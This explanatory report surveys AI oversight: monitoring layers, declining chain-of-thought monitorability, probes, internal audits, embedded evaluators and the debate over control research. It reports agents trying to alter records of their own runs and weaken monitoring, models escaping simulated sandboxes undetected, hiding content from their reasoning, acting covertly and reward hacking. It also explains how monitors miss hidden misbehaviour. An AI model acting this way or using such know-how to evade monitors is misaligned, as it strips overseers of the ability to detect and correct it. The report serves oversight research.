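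Close investigation is expensive, so only a few cases can get this far. METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face using about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million fragments from the agents' message board. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis, or about $300 per transcript if the message board is ignored. These transcripts were unusually long and the incident unusually serious, but at that price it would cost about $3 million to investigate the 10,089 flags in the example and about $300 million to investigate the full million tasks.

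METR also had to consider whether its AI assistants were accurately describing the agents they were studying. OpenAI's later layers raise the same problem. It is another form of the question of which models may serve as monitors.

The first layer of a staged system is a weak point, because later layers can't catch harmful activity that it doesn't pass on. A random sample of unflagged activity should therefore go to the later layers too, although this is a poor way to find rare cases. In the example, the single monitor leaves 989,911 tasks unflagged, ten of which are harmful, and a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none of those ten.

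The sample is much better at revealing a serious blind spot in the first layer. If careful review of 10,000 unflagged tasks finds nothing, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 unflagged tasks are harmful, or fewer than about 300 in total. If a new model began doing something harmful in one task in a thousand and the probes didn't detect it, the sample would contain about ten cases. The sample also gives every kind of activity some chance of closer review, even if the probes never flag it.

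OpenAI evaluates its system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of its current internal traffic. The audits are the closest equivalent to this kind of sampling. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they mostly cover behaviour that somebody noticed. Simulated attacks can cover behaviour nobody has seen yet, but they depend on the testers' imagination.

Coverage matters as much as the number of monitoring layers. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Auditing addresses whether outsiders can confirm such statements, and *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) makes coverage the first claim an independent evaluator should check.

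### More than twenty ways to lose sight

All these layers depend on signals that exist because of how developers currently build models. In a May 2026 study, Taylor and colleagues examined what would happen to those signals as the technology changed. From the literature and 25 interviews, they identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade.

Some monitoring problems arise as models become more capable. A model that can solve harder problems internally needs to write out less of its reasoning. According to Taylor and colleagues, evaluation awareness already threatens the validity of some audits. Agents will also do work that people find harder to understand, so a reviewer could have the complete record and still miss a problem.

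Korbak and colleagues describe several others that come from choices about training. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers whether or not the reasoning is in good English, and earlier research found that language models trained this way can drift away from it. If a developer rewards shorter reasoning to save money, the model might skip steps that a monitor needs. Because the same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the final answer, training a model to give pleasant-looking answers may indirectly make its reasoning more pleasant-looking too.

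Taylor and colleagues rated how likely each development was and how much damage it would do. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that the development happens, with the stated severity, before AI systems fully automate AI research. The ratings are the team's own judgements, and several pathways overlap, so the number twenty is a poor measure of the total risk. It matters more that so many of the pathways affect the same few signals. The team judges that newer oversight methods are not yet mature enough to take over.

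In a personal note on the study, Jordan Taylor called current oversight "Not great, not terrible", but was concerned that researchers might be working in unusually easy conditions without realising it.

### What AISI measured in December

Seven months later, AISI had measurements from testing new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. A Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main results.

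One test measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model could solve without writing any working. AISI expressed difficulty as the time a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

This matters for necessity because a monitor can no longer count on seeing the reasoning behind any problem a model can solve silently. But both times are estimates, and competition mathematics is not sabotage. An agent that had to steal something over several days, while adjusting to what it found, would need to keep track of far more than a 40-minute problem requires. The result suggests that models are now better able to carry out short schemes using silent reasoning, but it doesn't show that a model could carry out a long one without notes.

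AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models were bad at controlling what they wrote, and presented this as reassuring. By December, recent models were better at it than earlier ones, though they still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words of reasoning. AISI has no figures for how often models leave content out unprompted, because it tested only what they do when told to.

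AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it actually made. The rate was 32% for a newer model that AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, and below 15% for the models tested before these two.

AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, but the model still refused in 64% of runs, which the 45% figure excludes. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16%. The monitor did not necessarily catch the other 55% of runs without a refusal, since some attempts may have failed. The 45% could rise because models get better at hacking or because they get better at looking innocent. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, which fits the idea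 that long and difficult misbehaviour is harder to hide.

Models also seem to think about being watched. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. This is a problem for any monitoring that relies on models' propensity to think aloud, because that propensity is of little use if it weakens whenever a model expects its reasoning to be read.

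Google DeepMind also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a marked drop in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. OpenAI's agents had also tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. But their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. So far, the loss of monitorability has been greater in tests designed to measure it than in the incidents companies have caught. This is only mildly comforting, because companies may have missed incidents in which the reasoning was less transparent.

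Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. These changes can cancel out. If a model takes 100 bad actions and monitors miss 10% of them, ten go unnoticed. If its successor takes only 50 but monitors miss 20%, ten still go unnoticed. The second model will look much better to the company, since the monitors flag 40 bad actions instead of 90. As models become harder to monitor, a drop in flags becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour.

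Pachocki's study for OpenAI helps explain the trend. It measured two proxies for monitorability, which were how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes in its reasoning. Models that start out better at predicting text can do more without written reasoning, and some changes to architecture also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over what a model writes in its reasoning. Both proxies are imperfect, but together they indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

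If this is right, developers can't preserve visibility just by avoiding a few careless decisions, because part of the loss comes from changes that make models better. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it has seen no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

### What the experts dispute

The experts whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed disagreed about several questions that affect how much monitoring a model's reasoning matters, including whether models will stop reasoning in readable text altogether. Researchers have built models that use latent reasoning, which carries thoughts forward as vectors instead of words. Such a model can think for a long time without putting its thoughts into text, so the argument that it needs to reason in text no longer applies.

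The reasons to expect a switch to latent reasoning are mostly commercial. Text carries much less information than the thousands of numbers a model computes with at once, and if removing this bottleneck improves performance a lot, a company that refuses to switch may fall behind. However, developers use readable reasoning to find broken tests and faulty tools, and models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives them a ready-made way to reason in text. It would help to know how much latent reasoning improves performance at the scale of a frontier model, but companies have commercial reasons to keep that to themselves.

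Experts also disagree widely about how much it will matter if models use concepts that people don't have. A future model might write grammatical English, or have internal states that researchers can translate, and still rely on ideas with no good human equivalent. If this matters a lot, keeping the text readable would preserve less oversight than it appears to.

The experts also disagreed about honeypots. If a model takes a fake opportunity to steal its own weights, this could be the best available warning, or the model might have recognised the setup and played along. In the earlier Gemini experiments, models did something like this. People who trust honeypots will want to build many more, while sceptics will want to catch natural misbehaviour in real traffic.

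Many of the experts thought that, with enough effort, honesty training could become central to oversight as written reasoning becomes less necessary. However, a model that understands its training might learn to confess to misbehaviour only during training. Ordinary monitoring could provide some evidence of whether this is happening, because a company can compare a model's confessions with misbehaviour the company detected independently. This comparison will be easiest while the model's reasoning is still readable, which is a reason to start now.

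### Keeping the reasoning readable

Redwood Research proposes that companies report how much hidden reasoning each new architecture allows, measured by opaque serial depth. This measure, from Google DeepMind, is roughly the longest sequence of computing steps a model can take before it must produce something readable. Today's transformers have a limited depth, but a model that feeds its own vectors back into itself could have a very large one.

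The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including unreleased prototypes. Redwood wants prototypes included partly because an architecture is easier to abandon before a company has built its products around it. Outside evaluators would verify the reports. Interviews with staff and a way for employees to report false statements might be enough for them to do this without seeing the designs.

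Depth shows what a model could hide, which may be very different from what it does hide. Redwood therefore also wants stress tests, in which researchers instruct or train a model to do something harmful covertly and measure how often monitors catch it. Researchers could also study real misbehaviour from deployment and look for the largest step of reasoning that never appeared in the text. Depth would still miss some problems, such as agents communicating unseen by sharing parts of their internal memory, which might barely change the measured depth.

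Companies would have to reveal some of their intellectual property in these reports, but Redwood thinks the public interest outweighs this. A more basic limitation is that reporting doesn't itself preserve monitorability, since a company could publish an accurate account of how opaque its new model is and then release it. Redwood would have companies publish a policy on how they intend to trade performance against monitorability, but would let them decide how much of each to give up. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) is stricter, arguing that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

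Another remedy, which requires no new tools, is for developers to avoid training the model against the signal they monitor. If a monitor detects a plan to cheat and the developer penalises the model for it, the model may learn either to stop cheating or to cheat without mentioning it. Both avoid the penalty, and the monitor's output no longer shows which one the model learned.

The rule is harder to follow than it sounds. A company that finds cheating in the reasoning will want to fix the training task that made the cheating possible. Korbak and colleagues warn that even this could, over many training runs, select for cheating that doesn't show up in the reasoning. They also decline to recommend that companies show users the full reasoning. Users could report problems, but a company embarrassed by its model's reasoning would be tempted to train it to look nicer.

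Critics of a strict rule argue that shaping how a model reasons might make it much safer. Developers could reward valid steps and correct bad thinking directly, which is known as process supervision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, allows in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that this may turn out to be the right approach even if it makes models less monitorable. Korbak and colleagues themselves accept a version of the argument, saying that a company might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

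When a company uses process supervision to train on a model's reasoning, it is hard to know whether the model's alignment has improved. Readable reasoning is one of the main ways to check whether a model has become better aligned or only behaves better when it is being judged, and training on the reasoning weakens that check just when the company needs it most. Process supervision would be much easier to defend if the company had another good source of evidence that it had kept out of training.

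*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) suggests a way to train for readable reasoning without a monitor. The method rewards reasoning that, when read, makes the model's own output easier to predict. Nobody has to label thoughts as good or bad, so the model has no list of forbidden thoughts to avoid.

Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less monitorable, one of them by training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three, a promising result because it suggests that some of the loss is reversible. In models that had not been altered this way, the method helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses. But reasoning can make an action easy to predict without revealing the motive. From "I will now delete the old logs", a monitor can predict the deletion but not whether its purpose is tidying or a cover-up.

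### Probes as a fallback

If models' reasoning becomes unreadable, monitors will need something besides actions to read. Internal states are the leading candidate, because even a model that reasons entirely in vectors still has activations. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers invest now in methods for monitoring internal states, and OpenAI already uses probes as its first layer of monitoring.

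The results are encouraging for specific kinds of misbehaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat to obtain a reward, and that probes can detect it in real time and at scale. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Cheating is also a favourable case for probes, because agents do it often enough to provide many examples. Nobody has a comparable collection of real attempts by agents to escape a company's control.

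A newer method tries to remove the need for examples. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. A description that leaves out too much produces a poor reconstruction, so training pushes the first copy to include the information the second needs. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test but didn't write this down, so reading its chain of thought could not have revealed the belief.

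Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the findings by other means because nothing in the training directly rewards the descriptions for being true or even understandable. A plausible description could be wrong, and a reader could not easily tell.

Taylor and colleagues call methods like these a promising backstop, with simple probes already in some products and the more advanced tools still experimental. Training can make probes unreliable, just as it can written reasoning. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe flags a behaviour, the model may learn to avoid the pattern the probe detects while continuing the behaviour. So if companies want probes to replace readable reasoning one day, they will have to keep at least some of them out of training. They should also calibrate probes now, while they can still check the results against the model's written reasoning.

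## Auditing inside the company and from outside

When a company promises to keep some probes out of training, or to monitor every training run, its board, its government and the public mostly have to take its word for it. Auditing could give them better evidence, although people in the field use the word for three different activities. Auditors can examine a model before the company uses it, to learn how it tends to behave. They can review individual actions that a monitor has flagged, to learn what happened and whether it was deliberate. They can also check whether the company's safeguards exist and work, since a company could do the first two kinds of audit well and still have servers that nobody monitors.

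### Examining a model before use

Developers test their own models, and several also let outside evaluators test them before release. These evaluators usually work through an API, which lets them send the model text and receive its replies. This access is often enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, because evaluators can observe it doing so. It is much less useful for showing that a model has no bad tendencies, partly because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

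*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by the AI deception specialist Apollo Research and the evaluation institute AVERI, argues that outside auditors need much more access to models. They should be able to read the raw chain of thought, train the model further, and see its internal activations. They should also get a version with fewer safety restrictions, since safety training can suppress a tendency without removing it. If the developer's own testers can make a model less suspicious that it is being tested, outside auditors should be able to do the same.

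Evaluators who can edit a model's reasoning can run experiments that are impossible with prompts alone. In one such experiment, researchers removed the passages in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned about being tested, and the rate at which it acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.

Auditors with complete access to a finished model still miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. These are good reasons to test earlier and to check the company too, but the final version still needs testing because customers will use it.

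Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence before it continues:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

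Investigating the first claim requires access to the training process, the second requires only the model, and the third requires records of what the model did inside the company. A company can report only the attempts it noticed, so the evidence for "never" in the third claim is only as good as the company's monitoring.

### Reviewing flagged actions

When automated monitoring escalates a suspicious action, a person has to decide whether it is a real problem. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* describes how researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI analyzed this review work. At Anthropic, people review roughly thirty summaries a week.

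Reviewers need the agent's transcript, its instructions and often some knowledge of the project. With these they can usually tell what the agent did, and sometimes why, but not how often agents do the same thing without anyone flagging it.

The context is often the hardest part to get. Suppose an agent changes the settings of a filter that removes bad training data, and a monitor flags the change. A reviewer from the security team may not know whether anyone still uses the filter, whether a colleague asked for the change, or whether the new settings are unusual. To find out, the reviewer has to interrupt someone who knows.

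The agent hands over its code with an explanation of what it did and why. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that reviewers tend to accept this explanation, which makes their judgement less independent. A company could have reviewers form a first opinion before they read the explanation, but this would take longer, and the explanation is most useful to the reviewers who know least about the code.

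The problem can also grow as agents write more of the code and tests, because reviewers come to judge what looks normal by the agents' work. If the agents share a blind spot, their tests will probably have it too.

Reviewers also become less attentive when nearly every alert is false. The company may then remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, which is sensible if the rules are useless but dangerous if they guard against a rare one.

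Confidentiality can also hinder the review of alerts. An agent might be working with a customer's data or on the design of an unreleased model, which only a few employees may see. If none of the reviewers is among them, the review has to wait, or someone has to judge the alert from an incomplete record. Some of the most confidential projects, such as training the next model, are also those where sabotage would do the most damage.

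One way to address both the missing context and the confidentiality is to train the people who already use the agents. The engineer who assigned a task knows its purpose and already has permission to see the work. Engineers could learn how deliberate sabotage might differ from the usual mistakes, and whom to tell if they suspect it.

But the engineer also wants the task finished and can't see patterns across the company's other agents, so engineers are better suited to giving a first opinion than to closing a case. For the most confidential projects, the company could let one or two members of the control team see everything.

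To keep reviewers attentive, the company can mix staged transcripts of harmful behaviour in with the real alerts and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Reviewers who regularly see harmful cases have more reason to stay alert, and the company learns how well they detect them.

Even a few test cases are informative. If three of every thirty weekly summaries were tests, reviewers would see 36 tests in twelve weeks. If they caught all 36, the company could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 8% of similar cases. They might still miss a much larger share of the kinds of cases nobody thought to stage. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests, as models do.

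*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, uses staged attacks to test the whole process, from the first monitor to the human decision. GovAI finds that outsiders cannot judge this process from what companies publish. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how many flagged attacks get through later filters to a person. Suppose monitors flag 90% of attacks, later filters pass on 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 75% of what they see. The company could truthfully report a 90% detection rate even though only 54% of attacks led to any action.

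OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have flagged independently. GovAI notes that this result is not very informative if employees notice only the obvious cases.

GovAI wants companies to publish the share of activity they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of staged attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. OpenAI has given some of these figures. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of around 30 minutes. That coverage is impressive, but it applies only to coding agents. A company that already stages attacks could probably produce the other figures without much extra work, so it has little excuse for not publishing them.

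### Internal audit

Reviewers judge what the agents did, but somebody also has to check whether the monitors and the review process work. Many large companies have an internal audit department for this kind of checking. It reports directly to the board, so it is independent of the managers whose work it examines. The profession dates to the 1930s and is standard in banks and publicly listed companies.

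*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that AI companies were conducting internal audits across the whole organisation. Outsiders tested particular models, and certificates covered ordinary security, but neither showed whether a company was following its own safety framework. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The companies can choose who does the assessment.

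Gomez and colleagues divide the audits into three levels:

| Level | What auditors check | How quickly findings go out of date | How much the audit slows releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect real behaviour, and whether filters block harmful output | Quickly, as people find new ways around the safeguards | A lot |
| System | Whether access limits, logs, monitoring and incident response work in live use | More slowly | Moderately |
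| Governance | Who can approve, stop or override a release, and whether concerns reach them | Slowest | Only slightly |

The system level is probably the best place to start auditing AI control. System-level audits show whether safeguards work in live use, and auditors with a background in ordinary computer security already have many of the necessary skills, which helps because the field has few specialists.

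What auditors can establish depends heavily on what they are allowed to see. A written policy shows that the company intended to monitor its agents, but not that it did so. Interviews and incident records help show whether staff follow the policy, and the monitoring software and its logs show whether the monitoring ran.

How often a company is audited also matters. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company audited once a year could release three between audits. They suggest auditing some subjects more often than others, which makes sense because monitoring software changes far more often than the rules for escalating a concern to the board.

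They also see advantages in a mixed team, in which a permanent head of audit inside the company brings in outside specialists. The company can keep the most sensitive information with its own staff, while the outsiders contribute expertise and some independence. But the company still pays for the work, and the results go to its board. A board determined to release a model can ignore a critical audit, and the public may never find out.

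### Why developers need outside judges

Companies have an incentive to hide bad news, which is the usual argument for outside auditors. But even an honest company has trouble auditing itself, because its staff choose the tests, decide what counts as passing, and face the consequences if the result delays a release. They have also worked with the safeguards for so long that they may share the assumptions of the people who built them.

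METR's three weeks at Anthropic, where it had an insider's access, support this argument. METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one that it called "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic's staff had this knowledge but missed the problem, and an outsider working through an API would have had little chance of finding it. In summer 2026, an outside exercise at OpenAI also found gaps in the company's monitoring, which OpenAI says it has addressed.

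An evaluator with this kind of access, who usually works in the developer's offices, is called an embedded evaluator. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and the heads of Microsoft and xAI expressed general support.

More than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want every frontier company to host several evaluation organisations with different expertise. The evaluators would have the same access as senior employees doing comparable work, with exceptions for customer and other third-party data. They would control what they publish, talk directly to the board, and have protection against lawsuits and loss of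 funding if they reach unwelcome conclusions.

Some signatories run or work for evaluation organisations that would benefit from this arrangement. Their conditions are still reasonable, partly because a company can easily undermine an evaluation without interfering in it, by not inviting the evaluator back.

### Apollo's claims about monitoring

Embedded evaluators also need to decide what to look for, since a few people cannot inspect an entire AI company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. This focuses the work and makes it harder for a company to answer a specific criticism with general reassurance. However, evaluators may overlook a danger that none of the claims mentions, so they also need some time to follow up whatever seems odd.

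In their post on AI monitoring, monika_j and Hobbhahn of Apollo propose six claims about detection. The first three are coverage, capability and trust:

- **Coverage:** monitors run in every setting where the company uses its models internally. An evaluator could compare the list of monitored systems with independent records of where models run, such as computing bills. The worst gap would be a setting that nobody had put on the list.
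- **Capability:** if a rogue internal deployment occurred, the monitors would detect it. Evaluators can check this with staged attempts, within the usual limits of such tests.
- **Trust:** the monitors are trusted, which is hard to show when developers build them from their own internal models.

The six claims are meant to establish whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor, and whether the company would disclose the incident appropriately. They are narrower than a judgement on the company's safety. monika_j and Hobbhahn deliberately leave out sandboxes and action blocking, so a developer could satisfy every claim and still be unable to stop an agent it had caught.

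Evaluators have good reason to start with coverage, since it is the most factual of the three.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a first attempt at this kind of work. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control. They will look at training, evaluations and internal deployment, and at whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. These subjects match Apollo's four claims about the model, so the pilot does not mainly test the six claims about monitoring.

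OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This may be the most important term of the agreement. Apollo's access is "scoped" and could be narrower than a senior employee's, but readers will at least be able to find out what Apollo could not examine. The pilot began only in November 2026, so Apollo has not yet reported results.

METR and Redwood Research had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The visit was an incident investigation, but the same restrictions would seriously weaken a general audit.

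*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators work continuously instead of making short visits, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Without a process like this, even excellent evaluations could have no effect on what the company does. Apollo similarly warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions.

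### Checking without seeing

Secure hardware could let outsiders check some things without learning a company's secrets. At the 2026 control conference, Tanya Verma, a co-founder of Tinfoil, argued that internal controls are not enough. She described how a third party could run an audit agent on the same secure hardware as the company's model (*ControlConf 2026*).

The method relies on a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip that even the computer's owner cannot normally look into. The company and the auditor first agree on an auditing program. When the enclave loads the program, the chip calculates the program's digital fingerprint and signs it with a secret key built into the hardware. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program. If the fingerprints match, the auditor knows the company has not replaced the program with a more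 lenient one.

The program can then read the model's activity inside the enclave and release only an agreed result, such as how many runs it examined and flagged. The auditor never sees the prompts, code or model weights. This could help confirm coverage every day, which would be tedious for a person and would otherwise require constant access to confidential records.

However, the signature shows only which program ran. It does not show whether the program is good at finding sabotage or whether the company sent all its activity through the enclave. An auditor would still need an independent count of the company's computers or jobs to rule out a second, unmonitored system. The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody finds a flaw in the hardware. Secure hardware is therefore a promising addition to in-person visits, but it would not replace them well.

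### What California requires

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, is an exception. It requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, which can include models they never release. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule".

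The Oxford and SaferAI researchers constructed a generic developer from public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and looked for who was responsible for these duties. They found no publicly named person or team in charge of the risk assessment or the quarterly summaries, or with the power to pause or restrict a model. One named role could approve a model's temporary use before an audit was complete, but no named role could withdraw that approval.

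The researchers acknowledge that these companies may well have assigned the jobs internally. But an outsider who thinks an assessment is wrong cannot tell who is responsible for it, and the companies could publish a job title with almost no effort.

A bigger weakness is that a summary of the company's own assessment gives the state little means of checking that assessment. Illinois goes further in SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with that law. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers propose that companies publish summary figures and give complete operational data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute, which could check the figures without making everything public.

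Embedded evaluators could produce much of the evidence for the summaries that California's SB 53 requires, and the quarterly reports described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* would fit the law's default schedule. But the law's reporting duty doesn't give evaluators a right of access to the company.

### The case against letting outsiders in

Companies' most obvious objection is confidentiality. Evaluators working in the office may overhear conversations or learn how engineers approach a problem, even if they never copy a file. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests supervised workspaces, company-owned laptops, checks on what evaluators take away, and a waiting period before they can work for a competitor. Some senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With similar rules, evaluators might be less likely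 to take secrets to a competitor than employees, who may be free to join one without waiting.

Confidentiality is a better reason for delaying or redacting a report than for refusing an evaluation. The Forum's signatories would allow time-limited redactions to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety, and they rightly don't list avoiding embarrassment as a reason.

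Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach, and an AI company might fear the same. While evaluations are voluntary, only the companies that agree to them take on this risk. This is a good argument for requiring evaluations of every frontier developer.

Access can also make a company less secure. Remote evaluators need login details that somebody could steal, and the deepest forms of access could help a thief take model weights or tamper with a model. Working on site reduces this risk, because evaluators can use the company's equipment and never send the most sensitive material over the internet. Publishing a detailed account of a weakness in monitoring could also help attackers, and future models might learn from it in training. Evaluators should publish how serious the weakness was and whether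 the company fixed it, and give the technical details only to people who need them.

Independence is a more serious problem, because companies often pay their own evaluators. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks for a fair market fee. Apollo also refuses payment that depends on the findings, declines other grants and investments from companies it evaluates, and excludes staff with a financial interest. These rules are sensible, but an evaluator with only a handful of possible customers may still hesitate to upset one. A fund that companies pay into but do not control would help more.

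The terms of an evaluation can weaken its independence too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the report the public most needs. If evaluators accept one, they should at least be free to announce that the company withdrew.

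The shortage of expertise may be the hardest objection to answer, because money and contracts cannot fix it quickly. METR's pilot at Anthropic depended on one person. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had to leave substantial analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Evaluation organisations may have to take people away from research and pre-release testing to staff longer visits. Standard contracts and shared methods will save some time. Companies can also give more routine checks to their internal auditors, which would free the specialists to test whether the monitors can catch a capable model that is trying to evade them.

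## The case for putting the effort elsewhere

Many of the specialists who test monitors could be doing alignment research instead, and some of their colleagues think they should. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth (2025) accepts that early AI systems might scheme successfully, but argues that most of the danger comes from later, far stronger systems, and that controlling early ones does little to reduce that danger.

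### Slop from honest models

Wentworth divides the future into two stages. The first brings early transformative AI, which is roughly as capable as people and can speed up research dramatically. The second brings superintelligence, which is far more capable than people. Wentworth expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody first solves some hard technical problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. Control researchers hope that early AI can help solve them. Wentworth therefore thinks the main danger from early AI is that it will fail to help, not that it will attack people.

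Wentworth thinks the most likely failure involves no scheming. A company asks its early AI how to align a superintelligence, and the AI produces slop, which is work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. In most fields someone would find the mistake by trying the idea, but the company can't build a superintelligence as a test without risking everyone's lives. Its alignment team has only worked on weaker systems and misses the flaw, so the company goes ahead.

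The obvious precautions don't help much. If the team asks the AI to criticise its own proposal, the AI may give arguments that merely sound good to the team, because such arguments are easier to find than a real solution. If somebody examines the AI and correctly concludes that it isn't scheming, that doesn't fix the proposal, because a perfectly controlled model could have made the same mistake.

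How much this should reduce the effort put into control depends on how dangerous the second stage is. Wentworth thinks 2–20% is a sensible estimate of the chance that early AI schemes successfully. Suppose the chance is 10%, and that a good outcome requires surviving both stages. The table compares cutting the early risk by five percentage points with cutting the later risk by the same amount.

| Risk from superintelligence | Chance of a good outcome | With early risk cut from 10% to 5% | With later risk cut by five points |
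|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 9.5% | 13.5% |
| 20% | 72% | 76% | 76.5% |

If superintelligence is very likely to end badly, better control of early AI achieves almost nothing by itself. If the later risk is 20%, improving early control and reducing the later risk are worth nearly the same, and the one that takes less effort is the better choice. But this calculation treats the two stages as independent, and an early AI that sabotages alignment research also raises the later risk.

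Shlegeris replied that Wentworth's essay was a reasonable account of control's main limitations but not a good reason to give control less than about 20% of safety research effort. It seemed robustly good to Shlegeris to stop early AI from escaping or sabotaging research on a massive scale. Shlegeris's definition of control includes getting useful research out of a scheming model but not out of an honest one.

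This is a good answer about sabotage, but the point about slop still holds. If honest models write most of the bad alignment research, control as Shlegeris defines it is not the remedy. Some control work would still help, since a reviewer who can catch a deliberately flawed experiment should also catch some accidental flaws.

Defenders of control also say it gives alignment research more time and safe AI labour. One participant in the dialogue *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* argues that a much larger AI workforce could later do whatever people can do now to move beyond control, so today's researchers will find it hard to compete. This assumes that the AI workforce does good work, which Wentworth doubts. People would also need to understand the problem well enough to judge the results.

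A commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that companies will use the same labour to build superintelligence sooner, so alignment research may never catch up. Shlegeris replied that this argument counts against almost anything that gives developers more options, though that doesn't make it wrong. Greenblatt added that getting honest work from scheming models speeds up the race only if those models would otherwise have sabotaged it.

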